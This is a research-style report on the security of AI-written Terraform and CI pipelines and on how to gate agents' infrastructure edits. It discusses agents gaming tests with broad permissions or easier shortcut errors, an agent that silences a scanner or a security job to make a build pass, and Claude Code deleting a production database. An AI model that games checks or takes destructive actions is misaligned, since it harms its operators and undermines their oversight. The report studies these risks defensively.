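*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested the security of Terraform files that models wrote for 17 tasks from IaC-Eval. The tasks cover storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks on AWS. In May 2026, seven models answered each task repeatedly under three conditions: no security instructions, general advice such as to encrypt data and block public access, and a list of the exact checks to satisfy. Two scanners, Checkov and Trivy, then checked the files against their security rules. A file passed Checkov if it broke no rules, and Trivy if it broke none rated medium severity or higher.

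Each model wrote 170 files under each kind of instruction, and the scanners examined only those that Terraform accepted as valid. The table gives the number that passed:

| Model | Trivy, no security advice | Trivy, general advice | Trivy, exact checks | Checkov, exact checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 105 | 124 of 134 | 31 of 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 78 | 84 of 106 | 2 of 106 |
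| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 51 | 24 of 146 | 2 of 146 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 0 | 1 | 1 of 121 | 0 of 121 |

(The identifier in the test's settings suggests that the model called Claude Opus 4 was actually Opus 4.5.) WizardCoder, a smaller open model, produced valid Terraform 77.8 percent of the time, nearly as often as Gemini. But none of its files passed Checkov, so passing validation is poor evidence of security.

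The Checkov column makes the configurations look less safe than they are. Models most often broke the rule requiring event notifications on a bucket (583 failures), followed by the rules requiring a copy of the bucket in a second region (534) and logs of network traffic (229). A private bucket stays private without notifications or a second copy, and traffic logs help with investigating an attack but don't prevent one. Trivy's result is probably closer to what most people mean by unsafe. We can't learn much about permissions from either result, because none of the 17 tasks is about IAM.

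In *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Checkov on the answers that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 gave to all 458 IaC-Eval requests. The files typically broke between five and fifteen rules each. Checkov rated about three quarters of the violations as low severity or informational, and none as critical.

Nekrasov and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than 35 percent of the Kubernetes manifests written by ChatGPT contained configuration smells. None of these figures shows that people would do better, because there was no human comparison group. Barrak and colleagues found that agents and people introduced smells at about the same rate in real pull requests.

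### Does a working deployment reward broad permissions?

Suppose an agent has to write a policy for the shop's invoice service, and the test saves an invoice and reads it back. This policy passes:

```json
{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"], "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-invoices/*"}
```

An IAM policy that allows `s3:*` on every resource passes any test that a narrower policy passes, since excess permissions don't cause errors. But if the service also has to delete drafts and the narrow policy doesn't allow that, the narrow policy fails as soon as a test tries to delete one, while the broad policy still passes.

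Let *p* be the chance that the agent leaves a needed permission out of the narrow policy, so that the narrow policy passes with probability 1 − *p*. The broad policy always passes, as long as the tests check only that permitted actions work and no other policy interferes. An agent rewarded for passing therefore has some reason to choose the broad policy. The tests could also try something the service should not be able to do, such as reading the payroll bucket. If such attempts expose the broad policy with probability *q*, it passes with probability 1 − *q*, and the narrow policy is more likely to pass whenever *q* is greater than *p*.

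There is good evidence that ordinary tests miss insecure configuration. Kon and colleagues explain that their grader checks whether an IAM role exists and has a non-empty policy, but not what the policy allows, so a wildcard would pass. Repairing errors doesn't ensure security either. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025), feedback on errors made every CloudFormation template syntactically valid within five rounds, but Vargas and colleagues report that only 8.4 percent of the output in that study met its security rules after several rounds.

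Agents may grant broad permissions because their training rewards working deployments, but this is still a conjecture, since none of these studies varied the reward and then measured the permissions. Another plausible explanation is that models copy the public Terraform code they probably learned from, which Nekrasov and colleagues point out contains poor patterns. The security faults that Vargas and colleagues counted were mostly missing logs and backups, which have little to do with broad permissions.

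The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who used coding agents to help reproduce real failures for their benchmark. They observed that the agents tended to introduce a different error that was easier to trigger. The conjecture predicts this kind of shortcut, but this one didn't involve permissions.

Researchers could test this conjecture by training two copies of a model on the same deployment tasks and penalizing one for every permission the task doesn't need. If the other copy then granted more permissions on new tasks, that would support the conjecture. The answer matters more as companies use benchmark results to improve their agents. Google's *Disrupting the presentation layer using autonomous workflows* (2026) reports that the company's Kubernetes agents learn from DevOps Bench results.

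### Instructions, scanners and newer models

General advice alone raised the number of Claude's files that passed Trivy from 4 to 105. The model evidently could write most of these settings but left them out unless asked. GPT-5.4, however, did worse when given the exact checks than with general advice, which Vargas and colleagues attribute to the more complex configurations it then attempted. Instructions hardly changed the smaller open models' results.

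Vargas and colleagues also gave the models the scanners' findings and asked for one revision. The share of GPT-5.4's files that passed Trivy rose from 17.7 to 61.4 percent. The share that passed Checkov rose from 8.5 to 20.8 percent for Claude, but only from 0.5 to 2.8 percent for GPT-5.4. These percentages exclude files that the revision broke. GPT-5.4 had about 430 valid files to revise, and only 355 were valid afterward. A pipeline that sends scanner findings back to an agent therefore has to validate the revised files too.

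Newer models write valid files more often, but Hase and colleagues found no clear drop in rule violations. Files from GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, had 3,056 violations, 348 of them rated high severity. Files from GPT-5.1 Codex mini, released in November 2025, had 3,440, with 253 rated high. The lower high-severity count may not reflect a general improvement, since GPT-5 mini, released only three months before GPT-5.1 Codex mini, had 343. Newer models also tend to include more resources in each file, which creates more opportunities for violations.

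All these scores predate the current models. The newest model in the two security tests, GPT-5.4, is a generation behind GPT-6 Luna, which Barrak and colleagues used to classify pull requests. Judging by the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, current models probably write correct Terraform more often than any model in these tests did without help. The older tests barely measured whether models choose narrow permissions, so improvement there is harder to guess.

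## Can software measure the authority a change grants?

The benchmarks rarely test for excess permissions, but a team can use a program to check each edit for them before merging. Some of these programs search the text for known mistakes. The strongest can prove that a new access policy allows nothing the old one didn't. This comes close to computing the authority a change grants, which is the set of identity, action and resource triples it makes possible, but it works only for access policies.

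### Scanners that look for known patterns

The simplest check searches for one word. In the companies whose GitHub settings he controls, Houwing blocks every commit that contains `pull_request_target`.

actionlint, a free checker for workflow files, has a list of 18 expressions that an outsider can fill in, such as titles and branch names, and reports an error when one appears directly in a script. zizmor, another free scanner, covers more kinds of weakness, including excess token permissions and secrets passed on too widely. GitHub's own analysis engine, CodeQL, can also scan workflows. Checkov does similar work for IaC, with rules such as whether a bucket blocks public access.

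At least three of these tools should have flagged Nx's title check. actionlint's documentation uses almost the same line as an example of an error. zizmor's *Audit Rules* lists one rule for the trigger and another for outside text in a script, both dating from zizmor's first release. Houwing writes that CodeQL would have found the injection too. CodeQL is free for public repositories, but maintainers have to turn on scanning for workflows, and he concluded that Nx had no such tool.

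The attack depended partly on settings that were not in any file. zizmor can flag workflows that don't restrict their token, but it can't read the repository's default token setting. It can also flag a secret used outside a GitHub environment, as the npm token was. If the job names an environment, zizmor treats the secret as stored there, because it can't check where GitHub stores it. A scan of `master` alone would also have missed the old branches where GitHub Security Lab later found the vulnerable workflow.

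### How often the scanners are right

Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026), in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, compared nine scanners on 2,722 workflows from large technology companies. They labeled 54 of the workflows by hand and found 448 weaknesses. Precision is the share of a scanner's findings that matched these labels, and recall is the share of the labeled weaknesses that the scanner found.

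| Scanner | Weaknesses compared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| zizmor | Seven types | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| poutine | The same seven types | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| zizmor | Permissions, injection and triggers | About 0.4 | 0.71 |
| scorecard | Permissions, injection and triggers | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| semgrep | Injection only | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| actionlint | The five types it covers | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Zizmor found more than half of the weaknesses across the seven types, but about three quarters of its findings were false alarms. Of all 2,722 workflows, zizmor flagged 432 for possible injections and poutine flagged 61. A team that checks only the files a pull request changes would see far fewer warnings at a time, which makes false alarms easier to tolerate.

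The injection figures are rough because they rest on only 14 cases in five workflows. The scanner versions date from the first half of 2025, so the results are a fair guide to what Nx could have installed but not to current versions. CodeQL is not in the comparison because part of it isn't open source and Fares and colleagues couldn't run it locally.

The tools disagree partly by design. semgrep and scorecard report `pull_request_target` only when the workflow also copies the outsider's code. This keeps false alarms low but misses cases where the trigger is dangerous for another reason, such as a pull request title that runs as a command. zizmor flags the trigger wherever it appears. Its developers reject the common advice that the trigger is safe if the workflow never runs the proposed code, because attackers can often run commands in other ways, such as through environment variables.

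Scanners can also fail on unusual but valid files. YAML lets an author label part of a file and reuse it elsewhere by referring to the label. Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026) reports that zizmor's injection check crashed when a workflow used such a reference in place of a command. The bug has been fixed, but a team should still treat a crashed scan as a failure rather than a clean result.

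### Rules over a Terraform plan

A scanner that reads only Terraform source code can miss what Terraform computes from it. For example, the code for the British government's faulty trust policy named the right repository, but the policy that Terraform computed for the plan did not.

Terraform can export a plan as JSON, which a program can check. For each resource, the export lists the planned actions and the settings before and after. For the edit that gave the invoice service access to all the company's buckets, the relevant part would look roughly like this:

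```json
{"address": "aws_iam_policy.invoices",
 "change": {"actions": ["update"],
   "before": {"policy": "... s3:GetObject ... shop-invoices/* ..."},
   "after":  {"policy": "... s3:* ... * ..."}}}
```

Teams write rules over this data with a policy engine such as Open Policy Agent or HashiCorp's Sentinel. One rule could reject any change that adds a wildcard to a policy, and another could reject any plan that deletes a database. The second rule would catch the edit that turns on encryption for the orders database. The edited line looks harmless, but the plan lists the actions `delete` and `create`. However, someone has to think of each rule, and teams often write one only after an accident that it would have prevented.

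The plan also can't show a policy that contains an identifier AWS hasn't issued yet, which can happen when Terraform creates a bucket and its policy together. In *New S3 bucket and policy*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, the user bullpup597 wanted the plan to show who would get access to a new bucket, but it showed only `policy = (known after apply)`. According to the reply, Terraform treats a policy as a single piece of text, so one unknown value hides all of it.

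The forum suggests writing the policy as a structured Terraform block, `aws_iam_policy_document`. The plan can then usually show the known parts, such as the principals and actions. An anonymous note, *Computed/ Known after apply values in Hashicorp Sentinel*, gives the same advice for Sentinel, which treats an item as unknown if any part of it is unknown.

A rule that searches for `s3:*` finds nothing in an unknown value, so its author has to decide whether unknown values pass or fail. Passing them would be risky because they occur mostly in new resources, which often come with new permissions, but failing them would delay many ordinary changes.

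### Admission policies in a Kubernetes cluster

Kubernetes can check a change even later, when someone submits it to the cluster. After Kubernetes has confirmed that the sender has permission, and before it stores the object, it applies the cluster's admission policies. These can reject the request, or accept it with a warning. This one, applied to ClusterRoleBindings, stops the edit that made the shop's program an administrator:

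```yaml
validations:
  - expression: "object.roleRef.name != 'cluster-admin'"
```

The policy applies no matter which file, template or agent produced the request. It also blocks requests that violate it when they come from deployment tools such as Argo CD, whose administrator rights get them past Kubernetes' ordinary permission check.

The rule is only a crude measure of authority, though. It would also reject an edit that removes an account from an existing `cluster-admin` binding, which only reduces access. To allow that edit, the rule has to compare the new object with the old one, which Kubernetes makes available for updates. The rule would also accept a binding to a role that has the same permissions as `cluster-admin` but a different name, such as `shop-helper`.

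What a rule catches also depends on which Kubernetes objects it checks. A rule against privileged containers that checks only Deployments misses a privileged container started by a Job, the object for a task that runs once. Checking pods instead catches both, because Kubernetes runs all containers in pods. But Kubernetes then accepts the Deployment itself, and the team learns of the problem only when the pods fail to start.

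### Turning policies into logic

Comparing what policies allow, rather than how they are worded, avoids the problem with `shop-helper`. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018), Backes, Bolignano and colleagues at AWS describe Zelkova, a tool that does this for AWS policies. Zelkova translates each policy into a formula about a request. The formula is true if at least one allow statement matches the request and no deny statement does.

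Let P stand for the old policy's formula and Q for the new one's. The change grants nothing new if

> Q ∧ ¬P has no solution,

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". In words, no request exists that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. Logicians would write the same condition as Q ⇒ P, or "Q implies P". A program called an SMT solver either finds a request that satisfies the formula or proves that none exists. It doesn't have to try requests one by one, which would be hopeless with names of any length.

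For the invoice service, the identity is the same before and after, so only the action and the resource matter:

```text
P:  action = "s3:GetObject"  and  resource starts with "arn:aws:s3:::shop-invoices/"
Q:  action starts with "s3:"
```

The new policy doesn't limit the resource, so Q places no constraint on it. One solution to Q ∧ ¬P is the action `s3:DeleteBucket` on a bucket called `shop-payroll`. That request proves that the edit grants new access. P ∧ ¬Q has no solution, so an edit that restored the old policy would pass.

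Authority is defined as the triples in one set that are not in another. The solver determines whether any such triples exist, but doesn't count them. It therefore gives the same answer for this edit, which adds 4,239 action-bucket pairs, as for a harmless edit that adds one.

### AWS's "no new access" check

AWS now sells this comparison as part of IAM Access Analyzer. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, a team submits the existing policy, the new policy and the policy's type, and gets back `PASS` or `FAIL`. For the invoice service's edit, the check would return `FAIL` and identify the statement responsible. The team can run the check from a pipeline. A version for the VS Code editor accepts Terraform plans, so it can read the computed policy where the plan contains one.

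Removing a condition also counts as new access. In AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the old policy lets people start and stop only servers tagged with their own name. The new policy drops that condition, so the check fails it. The check should also fail the edit that lets Maria read invoices without a second factor.

Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99 percent of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds, although such questions can in principle be very hard for a solver. It returned "unknown" if it ran out of time or the question included something it couldn't handle. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* states that the current check returns `FAIL` when the analysis is inconclusive, so a pass is strong evidence that the new policy adds no access, but a failure may be a false alarm. AWS calls inconclusive cases rare but gives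 no figure.

The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, whose speakers built a simplified version of Zelkova, argues that Zelkova's formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for AWS policies. That is a fair point about the invoice service, where a search for `*` would catch the edit.

Backes and colleagues give an example that a search would miss. A policy lets anyone send messages to a queue if the messages come from one named source, a condition written with the operator `ArnEquals`. Changing the operator to `ForAllValues:ArnEquals` lets anyone send messages, because the condition then also holds when a request names no source. The edit adds no wildcard, and a reviewer could easily mistake it for a stricter rule. Zelkova correctly marks the first version as closed to the public and the second as open.

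Stedi, a company outside AWS, also wanted proof because it has to show that its employees' accounts can never reach customer data. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes the solver-based system the company built for this.

### Access that the comparison misses

The check compares two documents, but an identity's access usually depends on several. Some edits grant access without changing any policy's text:

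```diff
  resource "aws_iam_role_policy_attachment" "invoices" {
    role       = "invoice-service"
-   policy_arn = "arn:aws:iam::aws:policy/AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess"
+   policy_arn = "arn:aws:iam::aws:policy/AdministratorAccess"
  }
```

This edit gives the invoice service administrator access. Both policies are ready-made policies from AWS, and neither has changed, so comparing each with its earlier version shows no difference. The team would have to compare everything attached to the role before the edit with everything attached after it.

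Denials cause a similar problem. Suppose one policy lets Maria do anything in S3 and a separate one only denies deletions. If somebody removes the denial, Maria can delete invoices. Yet the second policy allows nothing before or after the edit, so by the formula the edit grants nothing new.

Chains of roles also distort the result of AWS's check, because the check treats a role's trust policy as a resource policy and compares it separately from the role's permissions. It correctly fails an edit that lets the invoice service assume the deploy role, but it would also fail that edit if the role could only read a public web page. Similarly, it fails a broader `iam:PassRole` permission whether or not the account has a powerful role to pass. To measure how much authority these edits grant, software has to follow the links from each role to the next. Datadog Security Labs' evaluation showed that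 scanners that try to do this are incomplete.

Comparing a policy with its previous version also misses excess permissions that were already there. The deploy role that intruders used after the Nx theft could already create administrator roles, so nobody had to edit its policy. To catch such permissions, AWS lets a team write a reference policy once, as a fixed limit, and compare every new version with it. In AWS's example, the reference policy denies passing any role from a folder of sensitive roles. A policy that exceeds the limit fails the check, even if the excess permissions are years old, but someone has to run the check on that policy first.

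Policies don't record whether an account belongs to a particular organization, so AWS's check can't evaluate an edit to a condition that depends on membership. AWS also offers an analyzer that searches the policies already applied across an account or organization for access from outside it. The analyzer can catch some of what the check misses, but only after the change has taken effect.

### What will a script do?

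Zelkova works because the AWS policy language is limited, with no loops and no way to run other programs. Shell scripts have both, and a developer who adds a line to `deploy.sh` doesn't change any policy.

No program can decide in every case whether a script will leak the cloud key. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any harmless program ever finishes, by checking a script that runs the program and then sends the key to a stranger. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program finishes. Scanners can still detect many malicious scripts, but an attacker can rewrite a script until it passes.

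Software can put an upper limit on the damage a change could do instead of measuring the authority it grants. In AWS, `deploy.sh` can do only what its cloud key permits, or what it can obtain with that key, and a solver can check whether the key's policy stays within a set limit. This method treats every edit to the script as equally dangerous, so it can't distinguish a corrected message from a theft. But it shows which scripts deserve attention, and narrowing the key's permissions reduces the possible damage from every script that uses it.

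### Checks that a change can switch off

A pull request can also alter the check it has to pass. Teams can silence zizmor's findings in a file called `zizmor.yml`:

```yaml
rules:
  template-injection:
    ignore:
      - pr-title-validation.yml
```

The setting is useful because zizmor raises many false alarms. But if the pipeline reads the file from the proposed branch, a pull request can add both a vulnerable workflow and the exception for it. Fares and colleagues describe a less obvious method, where an attacker introduces an outdated action or an invalid setting that makes a security job fail or be skipped. If the repository doesn't require that job to pass, the pull request can still merge. An agent trying to get a build to pass could make either kind of change without any bad intent.

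Admission policies have the same weakness when a team keeps them in the repository that its deployment tool reads. A merged change can then delete a policy, and a tool with administrator rights will carry out the deletion.

AWS's example pipeline avoids this by keeping the reference policy and the list of sensitive actions in an S3 bucket, and the commands that run the check in the build service's settings, so a pull request can't edit any of them. But the bucket needs its own protection. If it is one of the 40 that the invoice service can already write to, anyone who takes over that service can change the reference policy to allow more access, then propose the new policy.

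## Which changes can be left to an agent, and what should guard the rest?

A team has to decide which of an agent's edits may take effect without a person's approval. Letting an agent draft an edit is rarely a problem, since a Terraform file on a branch usually changes nothing until somebody applies it. However, planning can run commands, and a workflow file can run straight from its branch. A check is safest where the pull request it applies to can't edit it. GitHub, AWS and Kubernetes all enforce some rules from outside the changed files, and a team can use those rules to set how far an agent's edit may go before a person has to approve it.

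### What GitHub can enforce

GitHub requires a token to have a separate permission, beyond the one for editing the rest of a repository, to add or change files in `.github/workflows`. If a team withholds that permission from its agent's token, the agent can still work on the product, but it can also edit files outside that directory, such as `deploy.sh`.

For files like that, a team can require reviewers by path in CODEOWNERS:

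```text
/.github/    @example-shop/platform
/terraform/  @example-shop/platform
/deploy.sh   @example-shop/platform
```

Each line names a path and the team that owns it. If the shop protects `main` with a rule that requires an owner's approval, GitHub won't merge a change to these paths until a member of that team approves it. Without that rule, GitHub only requests a review from the owners. GitHub reads the list from the branch that the pull request targets, so a pull request that removes a reviewer from the list affects only later pull requests. The first line also covers edits to the list itself if CODEOWNERS is in `.github`.

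According to Houwing, GitHub workflows could originally approve pull requests, and their approval counted as the required approval. In 2022 GitHub added a setting to prevent this, but it still let workflows approve by default to avoid breaking existing ones. A team that relies on required approvals should check this setting, because otherwise an agent that can edit a workflow may be able to supply the approval too.

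GitHub has stricter defaults for its own coding agent, Copilot. It normally holds the workflows on Copilot's pull requests until someone with write access approves the run, and it doesn't count the approval of the person who gave Copilot the task. Both rules apply only when GitHub recognizes the agent. If a developer runs Claude Code on her laptop and pushes the result under her own name, GitHub treats it as her work and runs the workflows immediately.

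Agents that run inside the pipeline need their own limits. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, generally available since October 2026, give the agent read-only access by default and use a separate job with its own permissions for any writes. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. So a workflow's author can still give the agent more access than the defaults allow.

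### What changed in 2026

In March 2026 GitHub published a security roadmap for its pipeline service, citing the attacks on tj-actions, Nx and Trivy. It gave targets in months, which the table converts to approximate dates:

| Planned feature | Target | Known status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Locking actions to exact commits | General release in September | General release on 28 October |
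| Central rules on who and what may start workflows | General release in September | Public preview began in June |
| Secrets tied to a branch, environment or workflow | General release in September | No release confirmed |
| Separate permission to manage secrets | June to September | No release confirmed |
| Live record of workflow activity | Preview from June to September | No release confirmed |
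| Firewall for a runner's outgoing traffic | Preview from September to December | Logging only, in technical preview by July |

GitHub calls the central rules workflow execution protections. Actor rules list the people, roles and apps that may start workflows, and event rules list the permitted triggers. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* explains that an administrator can therefore let a contributor write code without letting them run the pipeline. A company can do the same with Copilot, which can be a listed actor. In evaluate mode, the rules report what they would block without blocking it.

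However, an actor rule checks only who starts a workflow, not what the workflow runs. Suppose the shop bars its agent from starting workflows, and the agent adds a command to `deploy.sh`. If a maintainer merges the edit, the maintainer starts the deployment, so the rule allows it and the agent's command runs with the cloud key.

GitHub used event rules for its default block on `pull_request_target` in public repositories. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) gives the original enforcement date, 2 November, but GitHub later moved it to 2 December and scheduled two two-hour trial periods in which affected workflows would fail. Administrators can exempt individual workflow files instead of allowing the trigger everywhere. The block doesn't apply to private repositories or to companies' own GitHub servers.

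A lockfile guards against movable tags by recording the exact commit to run for each action, including any actions it calls. The workflow itself can keep a readable reference such as `v4`. GitHub (2026) lets administrators require a lockfile, and its update bot changes the recorded commit in the same pull request as the version number. The lockfile keeps out code that nobody has merged, but GitHub warns that locking code doesn't show that it is safe.

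Since July, GitHub has held suspicious runs until they are approved in an authenticated web session, so a thief who has only a token can't release them (GitHub, 2026). GitHub hasn't published how it picks these runs or how many false alarms to expect (TechRepublic, *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*, 2026).

Each rule would have stopped some of the known attacks and accidents, if it had been in force at the time, and left others untouched:

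| Rule | Would have stopped | Would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Token without permission to edit workflows | The workflows planted by Shai-Hulud | Nx, where the attacker changed a script |
| Owner's approval on a protected branch | GhostAction's commits to default branches | Gheist's workflows on new branches |
| Environment limited to `main` | The theft of Nx's npm token | tj-actions, which ran inside ordinary workflows |
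| Approval before a pull request's workflows run | CodeBreach, with an equivalent rule at AWS | DataTalks.Club, where there was no pull request |
| Event rule against `pull_request_target` | Nx's title check | wfx-loot, which used valid accounts |
| Lockfile | The moved tags of tj-actions and Trivy | GhostAction, which wrote its own commands |
| Hold on suspicious runs | Gheist in public repositories | Gheist in private repositories |

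The middle column is optimistic, because it assumes that the attackers wouldn't have adapted, as the one at Nx did.

Two of the unfinished features would fill important gaps. If secrets were tied to particular workflows, a newly planted workflow would receive none, which would have defeated GhostAction even when the attacker had a valid token. The firewall could stop a malicious step from sending secrets to an unknown server, but in July GitHub described blocking as future work. Blocking would also have done little against tj-actions or Gheist, because both put the secrets in the workflow's own log.

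### Limits on what an edit can grant

GitHub's rules control whether a change merges or runs. AWS and Kubernetes can also limit the permissions that a merged or running change can grant. These limits work the same way whether a person, a disclosed agent or an undisclosed agent wrote the edit.

An AWS permission boundary is a policy that sets the maximum for a user or role. In the usual case, leaving aside what other resources' policies grant, a role's permissions are:

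> (what its own policies allow) ∩ (what the boundary allows) ∩ (what company-wide limits allow) − (what any policy denies)

where ∩ means "only what both contain". A boundary is most useful for a pipeline that has to create roles. The shop can let its deploy role do so only if every new role carries a boundary:

```json
{"Effect": "Allow",
 "Action": ["iam:CreateRole", "iam:AttachRolePolicy"],
 "Resource": "*",
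 "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"iam:PermissionsBoundary":
   "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/shop-limit"}}}
```

UNC6426, the group that took over a company's AWS account after the Nx theft, used a deploy role to create an administrator role. With this condition on the deploy role, AWS would have refused to create any role without the boundary. Even if the group had added the boundary to its template and attached `AdministratorAccess`, the new role could have done only what `shop-limit` allows. The protection fails if the deploy role can also edit `shop-limit` or remove boundaries, so the team has to withhold those permissions.

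The same boundary wouldn't have helped DataTalks.Club, where Claude Code deleted the course platform with permissions it already had and created no role. A company-wide denial could have prevented that loss:

```json
{"Effect": "Deny", "Action": "rds:DeleteDBInstance", "Resource": "*",
 "Condition": {"ArnNotLike": {"aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/emergency"}}}
```

This rule stops everyone except the emergency role from deleting a database. `terraform destroy` would still have removed other parts of the platform, but AWS would have refused to delete the database. AWS applies these rules only to member accounts of an organization, not to the account that manages it. A small business may have just one account, which the rules would not protect.

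Such a denial restricts the company's own identities, so it couldn't have fixed the British government's faulty trust policy. Only a correct trust policy, or a different type of company-wide rule that restricts access to resources and roles, would have kept strangers' workflows out of that role. Denying the role's later actions could still have limited the damage.

Kubernetes is stricter because it prevents users from granting permissions they lack, whether by creating or changing a role or by binding an account to one. Administrators can make exceptions by granting the `escalate` and `bind` permissions.

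AWS has no general rule of this kind. In a cluster, Kubernetes' rule would have blocked the equivalent of UNC6426's administrator role. It would not have stopped UNC4899, which stole the token of a highly privileged pipeline account, because someone who is already an administrator can grant anything.

For the same reason, the rule is useless when a deployment tool with administrator rights submits every merged file. If the tool has only the permissions it needs to deploy the shop, Kubernetes will reject a merged manifest that would grant more. Some legitimate changes will also fail, and an agent or a hurried colleague may respond by proposing broader rights for the tool, which a reviewer should check carefully.

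### Sorting by path

The limits can't cover everything, so a team still has to choose which pull requests a person should read. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend choosing by path. For changes to folders such as `.github/workflows`, `terraform` and `k8s`, they would require approval from at least one person other than the author and turn off automatic merging.

They argue against leaving the decision to each reviewer's alertness, partly because of circular verification and partly because agents' pull requests are reviewed less often. A path rule would also leave roughly nine in ten of the agents' pull requests in their data unaffected.

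The claim that such a rule "neutralizes" the risk of unverified changes is too strong. Nx required approval from a code owner and still merged its flawed title check. The paper's example folders also leave out many scripts that the pipeline runs, even though its own data suggest that such scripts are demanding to review. Pull requests that changed automation scripts went through an average of 3.11 rounds of outside review, compared with 2.22 for those that changed pipeline files.

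They also suggest flagging or rejecting agents' pull requests that contain no application code, to save effort on routine chores. This could make review harder because, taken literally, it would cover a pull request that changes only a trust policy, and that change is much easier to review on its own than among thirty edits to the checkout page.

### Sorting by type of action

Barrak and colleagues sorted infrastructure changes into types by what the changes do. They put a type in the "delegate" group if maintainers merged silent agents' changes about as often as people's and few of the changes looked risky. A type moved to "targeted review" if at least 15 percent of agents' pull requests broadened permissions or might destroy stored data, or if at least 5 percent introduced a smell. A type went into "further evidence needed" if maintainers merged silent agents' changes clearly less often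 than people's.

| Type of change | Group | Broadened permissions | Might destroy stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify settings | Delegate | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Fix | Delegate | 11.9% | 4.2% |
| Format | Delegate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Create a module or environment | Targeted review | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| Extend a module | Targeted review | 24.1% | 5.6% |
| Migrate to another platform or backend | Targeted review | 12.3% | 25.3% |
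| Refactor | Targeted review | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| Remove | Targeted review | 1.7% | 27.9% |
| Upgrade a version | Further evidence needed | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| Document | Further evidence needed | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Test | Further evidence needed | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Barrak and colleagues chose these criteria after seeing the results and warn that they "are not validated thresholds". Slightly different criteria would move whole groups of changes to a different level of review. If the limit for broadened permissions were 10 percent instead of 15, modifications and fixes would need targeted review, and formatting would be the only type left to delegate.

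The last group is also less worrying than it looks. Upgrades had few risk indicators and fell into it because maintainers merged them less often. But of ten refused upgrades by silent agents that Barrak and colleagues examined, automation had closed four as stale and newer updates had replaced three. The labels for documentation and tests were unreliable, and a manual check found only 7 of 20 correct for each. The figures on destroyed data are also tentative.

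The groups don't apply to disclosed agents, whose work maintainers merged less often for nearly every type. The study also didn't sample workflow edits specifically, so applying its groups to pipeline files is an extrapolation.

Reviewers can use the type of action to decide what to look for, such as new permissions in an extension or lost data in a removal. It is a poor basis for skipping review, because even in the "delegate" group roughly one modification in ten broadens someone's access. Skipping review would also depend on someone assigning the type correctly, and an attacker can easily describe a dangerous edit as a fix.

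### Five edits under three schemes

A third approach is to compute what each change newly permits, as AWS's policy comparison does for access policies. The differences between the approaches are easier to see on some edits to the shop's repository, shortened here:

```diff
  # Version bump
- uses: example/setup-shop@v3
+ uses: example/setup-shop@v4
  # New test job
+ test: {runs-on: ubuntu-latest, steps: [{run: npm test}]}
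  # Trigger change
- on: pull_request
+ on: pull_request_target
  # Trust-policy edit
- "repo:example-shop/shop:ref:refs/heads/main"
+ "repo:example-shop/*"
  # Database migration
+ ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN delivery_note;
```

We assume that the test job's workflow has a read-only token and no secrets, that the workflow with the new trigger runs code from outsiders, and that the migration is in the product's own folder.

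| Edit | By path | By type of action | By authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version bump | Review | Upgrade: further evidence needed | New code gets the job's access |
| New test job | Review | Test or extension, depending on the labeler | Nothing new |
| Trigger change | Review | Modification: delegate | Strangers may reach secrets |
| Trust-policy edit | Review | Modification: delegate | Every repository in the organization can use the role |
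| Database migration | No review | Removal: targeted review | Nothing new |

The path rule treats the harmless test job and the trust-policy edit alike, and it lets the migration through. Sorting by action catches the migration because dropping a column is closer to a removal than to what Barrak and colleagues call "migrate", which is a move to another platform or backend. But the same scheme leaves the two edits that grant the most access to an agent. Barrak and colleagues also have a separate label for broadened permissions, which should catch the trust-policy edit if a team applies it to each pull request. They required that label to find at least 70 percent of the cases, so it may miss up to 30 percent.

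Ranking changes by the authority they add correctly puts those two edits at the top, but it doesn't flag the deletion of the delivery notes, because the pipeline's login could already alter the table. Software also can't fill in the whole authority column. A policy comparison would reject the new trust policy, but the trigger change contains no policy to compare, so a scanner or a reviewer has to catch it.

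Whether the version bump can be left to an agent depends on how the shop refers to the action. With a plain tag, the action's publisher could already change what `v3` runs, so moving to `v4` gives the publisher little new power. With a lockfile, the new code gets in only when the bump is merged, and a reviewer has a specific commit to check.

These disagreements suggest combining the schemes. A path rule that also lists the pipeline's scripts by name can select pull requests for automatic checks instead of sending them all to a person. Comparing the old and new access policies can then clear changes that grant no new access, and a rule that checks the Terraform plan can block any change that deletes or replaces a database. Database migrations need a separate rule for commands that drop data.

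An agent could reasonably merge formatting changes, server size changes within a set range, and policy edits that the comparison proves narrower. Too narrow a policy may break a program, but the team can restore the old one. The agent could also merge version bumps after a waiting period. The malicious versions of the main Nx packages were on npm for about four hours, so a team that waited a week before updating would have avoided them. A person should still approve new triggers, secrets and trust policies, as well as new commands that run under the deploy identity.

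### How much review is worth its cost?

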